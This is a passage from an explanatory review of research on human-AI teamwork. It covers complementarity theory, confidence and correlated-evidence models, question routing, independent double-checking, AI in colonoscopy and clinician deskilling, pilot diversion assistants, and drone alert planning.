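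Campagner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions and a team that never overrules an answer its two members share, complementarity occurs exactly when two conditions hold. The person must override the AI in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right (Human Correction), and must accept more right corrections from the AI than wrong ones (Algorithmic Correction). If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

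This simple accounting shows how much harder complementarity is to achieve as the AI improves. In the invented example below, a person answers 60 of 100 cases correctly and makes errors independently of the AI. When only the AI is right, the person accepts its answer in seven cases out of eight and wrongly overrides it in the other.

| | AI right in 80 | AI right in 90 | AI right in 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
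| Both right | 48 | 54 | 57 |
| Only the human right | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 32 | 36 | 38 |
| Neither right | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Cases spoiled (one in eight) | 4 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| Rescues needed to beat the AI | 5 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 3, impossible |

However accurate the AI is, the person must correct five of its errors to make up for their own needless overrides, but the number they could correct falls from twelve to three as the AI improves. With the strongest AI, even someone who recognized every error would therefore lower its score. If the human and the AI tend to get the same hard cases wrong, the person can correct fewer errors, and improving on the AI's score is even harder.

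Real clinicians override AI much more often than one time in eight. Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then decided. In one set, 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI. They rescued 202 of its errors but spoiled 238 of its correct answers, and finished at 77%, compared with 80% for the AI and 76% for the radiologists alone. In another, orthopedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays rescued 45 cases and spoiled 9. They reached 88%, against 79% alone and 78% for the AI, a ratio of about 1.12. (These clinicians sometimes departed from an answer they shared with the AI, which also affected their totals.)

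Complementarity appeared in three of the seven sets, and in all three the clinicians were initially slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that clinicians corrected the AI often enough but couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong. Clinicians who were right at first kept their answer about 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, but those who were wrong at first also rejected the AI's correct answer about two-thirds of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead describe these four sets as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

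### Why confidence doesn't settle a disagreement

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that asking each partner how sure they are and trusting the surer one can backfire, even when both are perfectly calibrated. A calibrated partner's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so among patients to whom a calibrated doctor gives a 90% chance of disease, 90% have it.

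The theorem concerns any fixed rule that turns the partners' probabilities into a yes or a no. The only rules guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate partner, in any setting, are those that always follow the same partner, except when another partner is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities does not provide this guarantee, and neither does siding with the more confident partner.

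An invented example shows how this can happen. Two clinics see 100 patients each. In both clinics, the doctor and the AI estimate every patient's chance of disease at either 90% or 40%.

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Actually ill, clinic 1 | Actually ill, clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| 90% | 40% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 90% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 40% | 45 | 20 | 15 |

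In both clinics, 45 of the 50 patients whom the doctor rates at 90% are ill, as are 20 of the 50 rated at 40%, so the doctor is calibrated. The AI is too. Each gets 75 patients right alone, by calling the 90% group ill and the 40% group healthy. When they disagree, the partner who says 90% is surer, because 90% is further from 50% than 40% is. Trusting the surer partner therefore means calling all ten disputed patients ill. All ten are ill in clinic 2, where the team gets 80 patients right, but healthy in clinic 1, where it gets 70, fewer than either partner alone.

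Each partner's own track record is the same in both clinics. The doctor's 90% is accurate on average, but in clinic 1 it is useless whenever the AI disagrees. Only complete certainty avoids this problem, because when a calibrated partner says 100%, every such patient is ill, whatever the other partner predicts. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest a cautious division of labor, where one partner makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

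The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that collaboration fails on average. There are two ways around it. If the partners' errors are independent, combining their judgments can help for the same reason that a jury can be more accurate than a juror. Otherwise, someone has to record both partners' judgments on the same cases and see who tends to be right when they disagree. After seeing the outcomes for enough disputed patients, clinic 1 could learn to call them healthy and would then score 80. Outcome feedback gives people that kind of record, which is a theoretical reason to expect it to help.

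### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement can also mislead people. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a person treats the AI's opinion as independent even though it draws on evidence the person has already used. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

One of their examples shows how much independence matters. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor flags 70% of those who have it and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't, and an AI does the same. Because the disease is so rare, a patient flagged by either one alone has only a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag the same patient on the basis of separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI has only read the same scan in the same way as the doctor, its flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats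 that flag as independent evidence will wrongly put the chance at 83.1%.

Amin and colleagues build a general model in which the human and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, so more clues mean more precision. Write *p* for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, *h* for the human's and *a* for the AI's, and let T = p + h + a. A person who ignores the overlap then has an average squared error of:

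1/T + 2λa/T²

The first term is what the error would be if all the evidence were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The human alone has an error of 1/(p + h) and the AI alone 1/(p + a). If p and h are both 1, and the human already has two-thirds of the AI's clues, the formulas give these errors, where lower is better:

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Best choice |
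|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | Human alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | Human with AI |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | AI alone |

A weak AI makes the person slightly worse, because the harm from double counting exceeds the value of the few new clues. A strong AI does better without the person. Complementarity occurs only when the AI's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the human's. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. With these values of p and h, complementarity is impossible when the overlap is three-quarters or more.

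In this model, a person who discounted the shared evidence correctly would always gain from the AI's advice, however good the AI became. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI improves and people's use of it does not. The second condition is important because the model does not allow for people learning from experience. They also leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to later research, so nobody knows where radiology or any other profession falls in the table. The model could be used to design screens. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes an interface that would show the AI's uncertainty when a radiologist is likely to take its agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis.

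### A test across many kinds of question

If combining judgments is difficult, one could leave most cases to the AI and send people only the ones it is unsure about. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine collections. Some questions required expert knowledge, a web search or reading a long text, and others asked whether someone was being deceptive. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, answered the questions. For each question, Xu and colleagues took the most common of the model's 20 answers and the majority answer of the people who saw it.

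The researchers dropped one collection of questions because the model got 98.3% of it right. They then used part of the remaining questions to tune rules for routing each question to the model or the human majority, and tested the rules on the other 952. On those, the model scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9%, and the best routing rule 69.3%. That is about four more correct answers than the model alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

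There was little to gain from routing, because the model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. Rounded to 100 questions, these figures imply that both were right on 41, only the people on 9, only the model on 28 and neither on 22. Perfect routing would therefore have scored about 78%. The actual rules fell far short of this because they relied on confidence, and the model was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

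Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions on which the model was least confident, using 122 of them as a test. In one version, participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. This is technically complementarity, with a ratio of 1.02 between their accuracy and the model's, but most of the improvement came from accepting good suggestions. Participants improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

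In the other version, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, passed those it was unsure of to a person and assembled the answers. This raised human accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on web searches, but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. Each figure comes from a small part of the 122 questions, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The method failed on the deception questions because of how the model split them. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding something, the model produced sub-questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so the people had no opportunity to notice.

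These results may not apply to experts or stronger models. The participants were members of the public, some answering questions written for specialists. But in one of the deception collections, people were slightly more accurate than the model, and they tended to recognize social manipulation while the model detected technical threats. Xu and colleagues see deception as a promising area for complementarity, if someone can find a better signal than confidence for deciding when to ask a human.

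### Keeping the two judgments separate

Most of these difficulties start when a person has to decide whether to believe the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, which avoids that decision. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The procedure resembles the pooling of independent diagnoses by Zöller and colleagues, but needs no ranked lists or weights.

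Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, detection of fake videos and predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. The researchers simulated the tree by combining the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI, rather than testing it live.

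Its advantage comes from how it settles disagreements. Out of 100 cases, the person and the AI disagreed on about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of these and wrong in 13:

| When person and AI disagree | Cases | Right with AI advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21 | 34%, about 7 cases | 71%, about 15 cases |
| AI wrong | 13 | 80%, about 10 cases | 47%, about 6 cases |
| Total | 34 | about 17 or 18 cases | about 21 cases |

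People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, which protected them from bad advice but also meant they didn't use most of the good advice. The second person in the tree had no answer of their own to defend and sided with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They did better overall because the AI was usually right.

The comparison slightly favors the tree, because the tree requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised person works alone. Part of the gain may come from the extra opinion. The tree also depends on people who can do the task. In hotel reviews, where unaided participants were right only 51.1% of the time, advice with some kinds of explanation did better than the tree.

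Beating AI advice is also an easier standard than complementarity. The tree improved on advice in every dataset, but in some it still did worse than the AI alone, which can happen when the AI is much more accurate than the people. For yes-or-no questions, the tree gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI. If each person is right 70% of the time and all errors are independent, the two people outvote the AI in 49% of the cases where it is wrong and 9% of the cases where it is right. The tree is then right 82.6% of the time with an AI that is right 80% of the time, but only 86.8% of the time with an AI that is right 90% of the time. If the AI's accuracy is above about 84%, beating it would require giving it more than one vote in three or using an expert as the tiebreaker.

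The tree also needs a case that will wait for a second person, so it suits single decisions better than real-time tasks.

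## Colonoscopy: live detection and single classification in the same procedure

Colonoscopy combines a real-time task with single decisions, and AI systems now help with both. The doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and then slowly withdraws it, searching the video for polyps, the small growths from which most bowel cancers develop. The picture changes as the camera moves, so an unnoticed polyp soon leaves the screen. But once the doctor finds a polyp, they can hold the camera on it while deciding what it is.

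Computer-aided detection (CADe) helps find polyps, and computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) helps classify them. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance from the body that advises England's National Health Service, covers ten products. All ten offer CADe, and four also offer CADx.

| | Detection (CADe) | Diagnosis (CADx) |
|---|---|---|
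| What the AI takes in | Live video during the search | The view of one polyp |
| What the doctor sees | A box around a suspicious spot, sometimes with a sound | A prediction of whether the polyp is precancerous |
| What the doctor does next | Looks at the spot and decides whether it is a polyp | Decides whether to remove the polyp and whether to send it to a laboratory |
| Does the situation wait? | Only if the doctor notices something and stops | Yes, while the doctor keeps the polyp in view |

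Diagnosing polyps during the procedure could save work. English screening guidelines let doctors discard some small, harmless-looking polyps without laboratory tests, and European guidelines let doctors leave certain tiny polyps in place if they are confident that the polyps are not precancerous.

The doctor controls the pace of a colonoscopy and can go back for a second look, so errors are easier to correct than when flying an aircraft. But a doctor who doesn't notice a polyp has no reason to go back for it, so a detection system has to mark the polyp while it is on the screen.

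### What the detection trials found

Trials usually report the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous polyp. In 2024, Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomized trials of detection AI, covering 36,201 cases. The table combines results from their analysis, as reported in HealthDay's *Computer-Aided Detection Colonoscopies Tied to Improved Adenoma Detection Rate* and *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (2025).

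| Per 100 colonoscopies | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7 | 44.7 |
| Adenomas found | 78 | 98 |
| Patients with advanced neoplasia | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Non-precancerous polyps removed | | almost 20 more |

Advanced neoplasia means cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancers, judging by their size or microscopic appearance. Slightly more patients had at least one such lesion detected with AI. But the average number detected per colonoscopy did not differ, according to *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024), a summary from the American College of Physicians. Withdrawing the camera took about half a minute longer with AI.

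Some trials measured misses directly by having doctors examine each patient twice in a row. The miss rate is the percentage of all adenomas found that were found only in the second examination. AI cut it from 35.3% to 16.1%. The true rates must be higher, because this measure leaves out adenomas that both examinations missed.

*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) covered 48 randomized trials with 38,986 patients. Three widely tested products raised the detection rate by 15% to 26% in relative terms. The rate was higher with AI in 42 of the 48 trials, though sometimes only slightly. In a German trial with 1,627 patients, it was 41% with AI and 39% without.

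Doctors always knew whether the AI was on, and some may have searched harder because researchers were watching. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, the review that informed the NICE guidance.

False alarms are harder to count. NICE found little data on how often the systems mark something that isn't a polyp, although the available figures did not suggest a problem. Studies usually counted a false alarm when the doctor disagreed with the AI, which assumes the doctor was right. Removing a harmless polyp is a different kind of error, because the AI marked a real growth and the doctor agreed to remove it. A meta-analysis of 28 trials, cited in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026), found that AI raised the removal rate for hyperplastic polyps, a mostly harmless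 type, by 39%.

Doctors who already find many adenomas may gain little from AI. It made no difference to detection by the highly experienced doctors in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026). *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 1,356 participants at hospitals with high detection rates, found a significant gain only in an exploratory subgroup of patients with positive stool tests. The meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) found that less experienced doctors benefit, but NICE judged the evidence too mixed to conclude whether they benefit more than experienced doctors.

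### Why more adenomas need not mean fewer cancers

Patients of doctors with high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. Shinozaki and colleagues cite an estimate that each percentage-point rise in the detection rate reduces cancers that appear between examinations by 3%. If that estimate holds for gains from AI, an 8-point gain would prevent about 22% of those cancers (1 − 0.97^8).

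NICE's clinical experts doubted that this relationship holds for AI-assisted colonoscopy. The evidence for it predates AI, when a rise in the detection rate probably meant better technique. A doctor who inspects the bowel more thoroughly exposes more lesions of every kind, including dangerous ones. Detection AI marks only what the camera already shows, so it can raise the detection rate without the thoroughness that made the rate a good predictor of cancer.

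Most of the extra polyps are also small. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (Ba, Qi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 trials that counted polyps by size. With AI, the average number found rose by 0.21 standard deviations for polyps up to 5 mm, 0.02 for those of 6 to 9 mm and 0.01 for larger ones. The paper rates the certainty of these estimates as low or very low. One of NICE's experts said fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancers.

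The evidence conflicts on sessile serrated lesions, which are harder to spot than adenomas and can also become cancerous. Downes and colleagues found no statistically significant gain for any product, while Shinozaki and colleagues found gains for two.

Extra detection can also lead to more follow-up colonoscopies, which cost money and are unpleasant for patients. In Hsu and colleagues' trial, the additional tiny adenomas led to more intensive surveillance. Downes and colleagues found no data on whether AI reduces later cancers or deaths.

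Quality-assurance AI, which monitors how the doctor handles the camera, may do more than detection AI for the lesions that matter. It can, for example, show a speedometer that warns when withdrawal is too fast. *Computer-aided quality assurance versus standard colonoscopy* (Cold, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for a missed adenoma: the doctor may fail to recognize it on the screen, stool or fluid may hide it, or the camera may never show that part of the bowel. Detection AI addresses only the first.

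In six randomized trials with 5,687 colonoscopies, doctors using quality-assurance systems found adenomas in 34.7% of procedures, compared with 26.5% without them. In the trials that reported advanced adenomas, the detection rate for these rose from 6.7% to 10.6%. Two of the six trials used a system that also marked polyps, so feedback on technique may not explain the whole gain. The starting rate was also lower than in most detection trials, which left more room to improve, and five of the trials took place in China. Even so, the results suggest that in a continuous task, AI may help more by improving what the person does from moment to moment than by pointing to what is already on the screen.

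The two bodies of evidence also overlap. Shinozaki and colleagues' 48 detection trials include one that Cold and colleagues classify as quality assurance, and that trial had the largest relative gain of the 48, from 8% to 17%.

### Classifying a polyp already found

There is much less evidence for diagnostic AI. Downes and colleagues found nine studies of doctors using it during live procedures, each covering 61 to 630 polyps. In some, doctors with AI recognized more of the precancerous polyps than doctors alone. Others found the opposite or no clear difference, and some did not report the comparison. The studies differed too much to pool, so the review gives no overall figure for sensitivity or specificity. It also cites two meta-analyses of tiny polyps in the lower bowel that found neither benefit nor harm from adding AI.

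Many of the accuracy figures may also be too high, because studies often excluded polyps that the doctor had classified with low confidence. For example, if a doctor using AI classifies 70 polyps with high confidence and gets 63 right, then gets 18 of 30 others right, accuracy is 90% for the confident classifications but 81% overall. Studies also often treated sessile serrated lesions as harmless, so a system could be marked correct for dismissing a polyp that might become cancerous.

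In colonoscopy, AI has measurably improved the continuous search for polyps but has not clearly improved the single decision of classifying them. One likely reason is that a detection mark is easier to check. The doctor can look where the box is and often see at once whether there is a polyp. When the doctor disagrees with a diagnostic label, nothing on the screen shows who is right, much as in the diagnostic trials with chatbots. A laboratory can settle the question later, unless the doctor discards the polyp or leaves it in place. The contrast is only suggestive, because detection and classification studies measure different outcomes and detection has had far more trials.

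Guidelines differ on whether to use AI for detection while the evidence is incomplete. NICE allows hospitals to use six of the detection products for four years while the companies collect data on cancers and on the types of polyp found. Its economic analysis gave each product only about a 50% chance of being cost-effective. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) reports that current guidance makes no definitive recommendation for or against routine use, because the effects on advanced lesions, cancer and deaths remain uncertain. Guidelines agree more about AI for diagnosis. NICE restricts it to research, and Downes and colleagues found no guideline that recommended it.

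### Why there is no AI-alone score

The AI cannot examine a bowel alone, because it can detect only what the doctor points the camera at. The detection trials therefore have no score for the AI alone, so they can show augmentation but not complementarity. If that score were set to zero, any improvement on the doctor would count as complementarity. Recordings can provide a score, as in the simulated and clip-based endoscopy datasets that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, but someone has already chosen what to show the AI.

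Unlike in detection, the AI can classify a polyp on its own once the polyp is on the screen. Downes and colleagues include a 2024 randomized trial by Djinbachian and colleagues that compared autonomous AI with AI-assisted doctors. A full test of complementarity would also need to measure how well unaided doctors classify the same kinds of polyps.

### When the AI is switched off

The detection trials use the unassisted doctor as their baseline, but working with AI may change how well doctors perform without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centers that introduced detection AI in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared detection rates in unassisted colonoscopies during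 the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced.

| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

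Whether the AI helped depends on which unassisted rate is used for comparison. The detection rate with AI was 1.13 times the rate without it in the same period, which looks like augmentation, but only 0.89 times the rate before AI was introduced. Both differences could be due to chance. Still, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if their control groups include doctors whose unaided performance has already declined.

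The study was observational, however, and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. On January 1, 2022, partway through the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. This freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex does not remove unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of the unassisted cases. The researchers also lacked withdrawal times, so they could not rule out that doctors with more patients spent less time looking. The fall was larger at the two centers with the highest initial rates. This could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good period is often followed by a more ordinary one.

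In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. If the AI reliably spots polyps, doctors may practice spotting them less and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel and choosing what to do next. This becomes unsafe if the AI fails and nobody has kept up the skill of spotting polyps unaided, so they recommend regular practice with the AI off. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. They fear that doctors will wait for the AI's box to appear instead of searching. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

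A longer study found no such decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one center for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before AI improved even in procedures without it, while those with lower rates neither improved significantly nor declined. This study was also observational, and some of its researchers had helped develop the AI system. A large British study measured detection before hospitals introduced the AI and after they withdrew it, but NICE judged that changes in patient mix made any difference hard to interpret.

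The Polish decline illustrates a problem for any long-running human-AI team, whether or not AI caused it. Heydari points out that taking the AI away shows what a person can do now, but not what they could have done had they never used it. Finding that out requires a comparison group that has practiced without AI. In a field experiment in education that Heydari cites, students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better while they could use it, but later did worse without it than a control group that had practiced unaided. A version designed for tutoring largely avoided this harm, so the effect depended partly on the kind of help.

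How people ask for help may also matter. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave people a puzzle from Connect Four (139 participants) or Othello (111) and a chatbot that had access to the best next move. The participants then solved similar puzzles alone. Those who thought aloud in their messages tended to do better later (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked directly for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22). Later scores were also higher when the chatbot had explained the position and lower when it had supplied the next move. The correlations are modest and don't show that thinking aloud caused the better scores, since people who already understood the game may have had more to say about it.

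## Pilots and drone supervisors: continuous support, recommendations and alerts

A pilot can't pause to think the way a doctor can while holding the camera on a polyp during a colonoscopy. After an engine failure, the plane keeps burning fuel and the nearest runway changes while the pilot decides where to land. An AI system could recommend an airport once the emergency has begun, or it could point out problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, so that the pilot already knows the options when something goes wrong.

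The argument for helping pilots throughout the flight is based on situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A pilot who gets a recommendation in mid-emergency has little time to look for facts that might rule out the suggested airport. A pilot who has been following the weather and the runways can use those facts to choose an airport, then treat any recommendation as a second opinion. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better situation awareness tend to perform moderately better, though this doesn't prove that the awareness caused the better performance.

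### Four versions of a diversion assistant

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested the idea on 32 professional pilots from German airlines, who had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot sat alone at a simulated Airbus A320, next to a tablet that could list the surrounding airports with their weather, runways and distance. Four groups of eight pilots used different versions of the tablet software:

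| Version | During normal flight | Once an emergency begins |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | A table of airports, without AI |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The table, ranked by the AI, with up to three airports recommended |
| Continuous support | The table, with possible problems in yellow or red | The same, with the colors adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | The table, with possible problems in yellow or red | Recommendations |

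The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand. It rated each airport on many criteria, such as the fuel left on arrival, and penalized failing a criterion more than it rewarded exceeding one. It used no machine learning, but it had so many criteria that a pilot would have struggled to work out why it ranked one airport first.

Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order. First, an engine failed on the way from Geneva to London, and the formula ranked Paris Charles de Gaulle first, a sound choice. Then a passenger had an apparent heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the formula ranked Casablanca first. Finally, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the formula ranked Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternative to Hamburg, so other flights would be diverting there too, but the formula did not account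 for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, and wanted to see which pilots would think of the traffic themselves.

### What the pilots decided, and how fast

After the engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle, and after the heart attack 31 chose Casablanca. Pilots without AI mostly made the same choices, so these two cases provide some evidence about speed but little about the quality of decisions. The groups' choices differed after the Hamburg closure.

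| Version | Decision time after the engine failure | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 85 seconds faster than baseline | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 99 seconds faster | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 119 seconds faster | 3 of 8 |

Pilots who had only recommendations overlooked the traffic more often than pilots without AI, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 one-sided, about 0.04 two-sided). The differences among the three AI versions are much less certain. If recommendations alone and the combined version were equally good, a gap as large as 6 against 3 would still occur about 30% of the time. The study therefore gives good reason to worry about recommendations on their own, but only weak evidence that continuous support reduces the danger.

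The pilots without AI did best in this case. Continuous support recommended nothing, but its highlighting seems to have biased some pilots toward Hanover. The runway in Berlin was slightly wet, and the software marked this in red. Pilots who saw no colors dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore, although they considered the runway safe.

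The results for speed favor starting support early, with some qualifications. After the engine failure, continuous support clearly beat the baseline, with or without recommendations, while the evidence for recommendations alone was weaker (p = 0.066). After the heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues treat this as significant at a lenient 10% threshold (p = 0.073), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. The pilots' comments fit the proposed mechanism. Many in the combined group had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, whereas pilots with recommendations alone had to check Casablanca from scratch.

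Timing started when a pilot opened the emergency screen, so these times exclude any earlier planning. This is a reasonable way to measure help in an emergency, because pilots can spare a minute much more easily while cruising quietly than when a passenger is sick. But continuous support may have moved some of the work earlier without reducing the total.

A plan can also go out of date. Pilots spent several minutes securing the failed engine, and by the time they began choosing an airport, the aircraft had moved and they had to reorient themselves. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near Hamburg. Nobody was in a hurry by then, and decision times did not differ detectably between the groups.

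All 32 pilots accepted the colored hints. Seventeen liked the recommendations or asked for them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. But 30 said the main benefit was seeing so much information in one place, which even the baseline tablet provided. Today's pilots have to collect it from several sources, so the "human alone" condition was already better equipped than a normal cockpit.

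The study had no AI-alone arm. We know which airport the formula ranked first in each emergency, but three cases are too few for a baseline, especially when the researchers designed one of them to expose the formula's blind spot. Most diversions also have no single right answer. The study can therefore show augmentation but not complementarity. With the AI's help, pilots were faster after the engine failure but did not choose better airports after the Hamburg closure. The pilots also worked without a second pilot, who might have considered the traffic.

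An overlapping team made a similar comparison on a task without time pressure. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people choose investment funds with two assistants. One recommended funds, and the other asked people to write out their reasoning, then commented on it. The commenting assistant led to slightly better decisions, while the recommending one offered more new ideas for less effort. Participants split evenly over which they preferred. Both studies suggest that AI can improve a decision by supporting the reasoning that leads to it. A pilot dealing with a failed engine has no time to write out their reasoning, so in flight that support has to come before the emergency.

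### How much an alert needs to say

Some problems can't wait for a plan, so the person needs an alert. Spoken alerts take time, and another problem may begin while the software is describing the first. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) studied this trade-off in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, a preregistered experiment in which 114 people recruited online supervised four simulated drones. The screen showed 24 numbers, such as each drone's battery level and altitude, which changed every 2.25 seconds. Participants had to click on any number that became critical. Each of the 20 scenes lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems, with no color or flashing to mark them. A briefing before each scene warned of either 75% or 30% of the problems to come.

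A voice assistant also gave alerts, but it didn't have time to announce every problem. For 56 participants, it announced problems in the order they arose, naming each in full, as in "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep. For the other 58, a planning program took the briefing into account. If the participant already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, the program could shorten the alert to "battery low" and use the time saved to announce a problem the participant did not expect. A full alert took 2.8 seconds on average and a shortened one 1.7, so six seconds was enough for two full alerts or three short ones.

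| Share of problems caught | Full alerts, in order | Planned alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Scenes with a detailed briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Scenes with a sparse briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Problems that arose late in a scene | 47.3% | 89.5% |

People understood the short alerts well. Their first click after one was right 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29% that Das and colleagues would expect from someone who knew only the words of the alert. Participants took about 0.6 seconds longer after a short alert ended than after a full one did, because they had to work out which drone it referred to. But short alerts ended more than a second earlier, so people still reached the right number about half a second sooner.

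The gain from planned alerts was large after a sparse briefing and too small to distinguish from chance after a detailed one. Simulations had predicted that well-briefed people would benefit most, since they can fill in the most missing detail. The result is probably due to which problems each program chose to announce. The planning program announced 94% of the problems that the briefing had left out, whereas the ordinary assistant announced 38%. The ordinary assistant also announced none of the late problems, because it had used up its speaking time before they arose.

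The two assistants differed in which problems they announced, when and in how much detail, as Das and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment supports the combination of these differences rather than short wording in particular. An assistant that gave full messages but put unexpected problems first might have done almost as well. The program also had an exact record of what each participant had read. In a real control room, it would have to infer what the operator had noticed, and if it was wrong, "battery low" could send the operator to the wrong drone.

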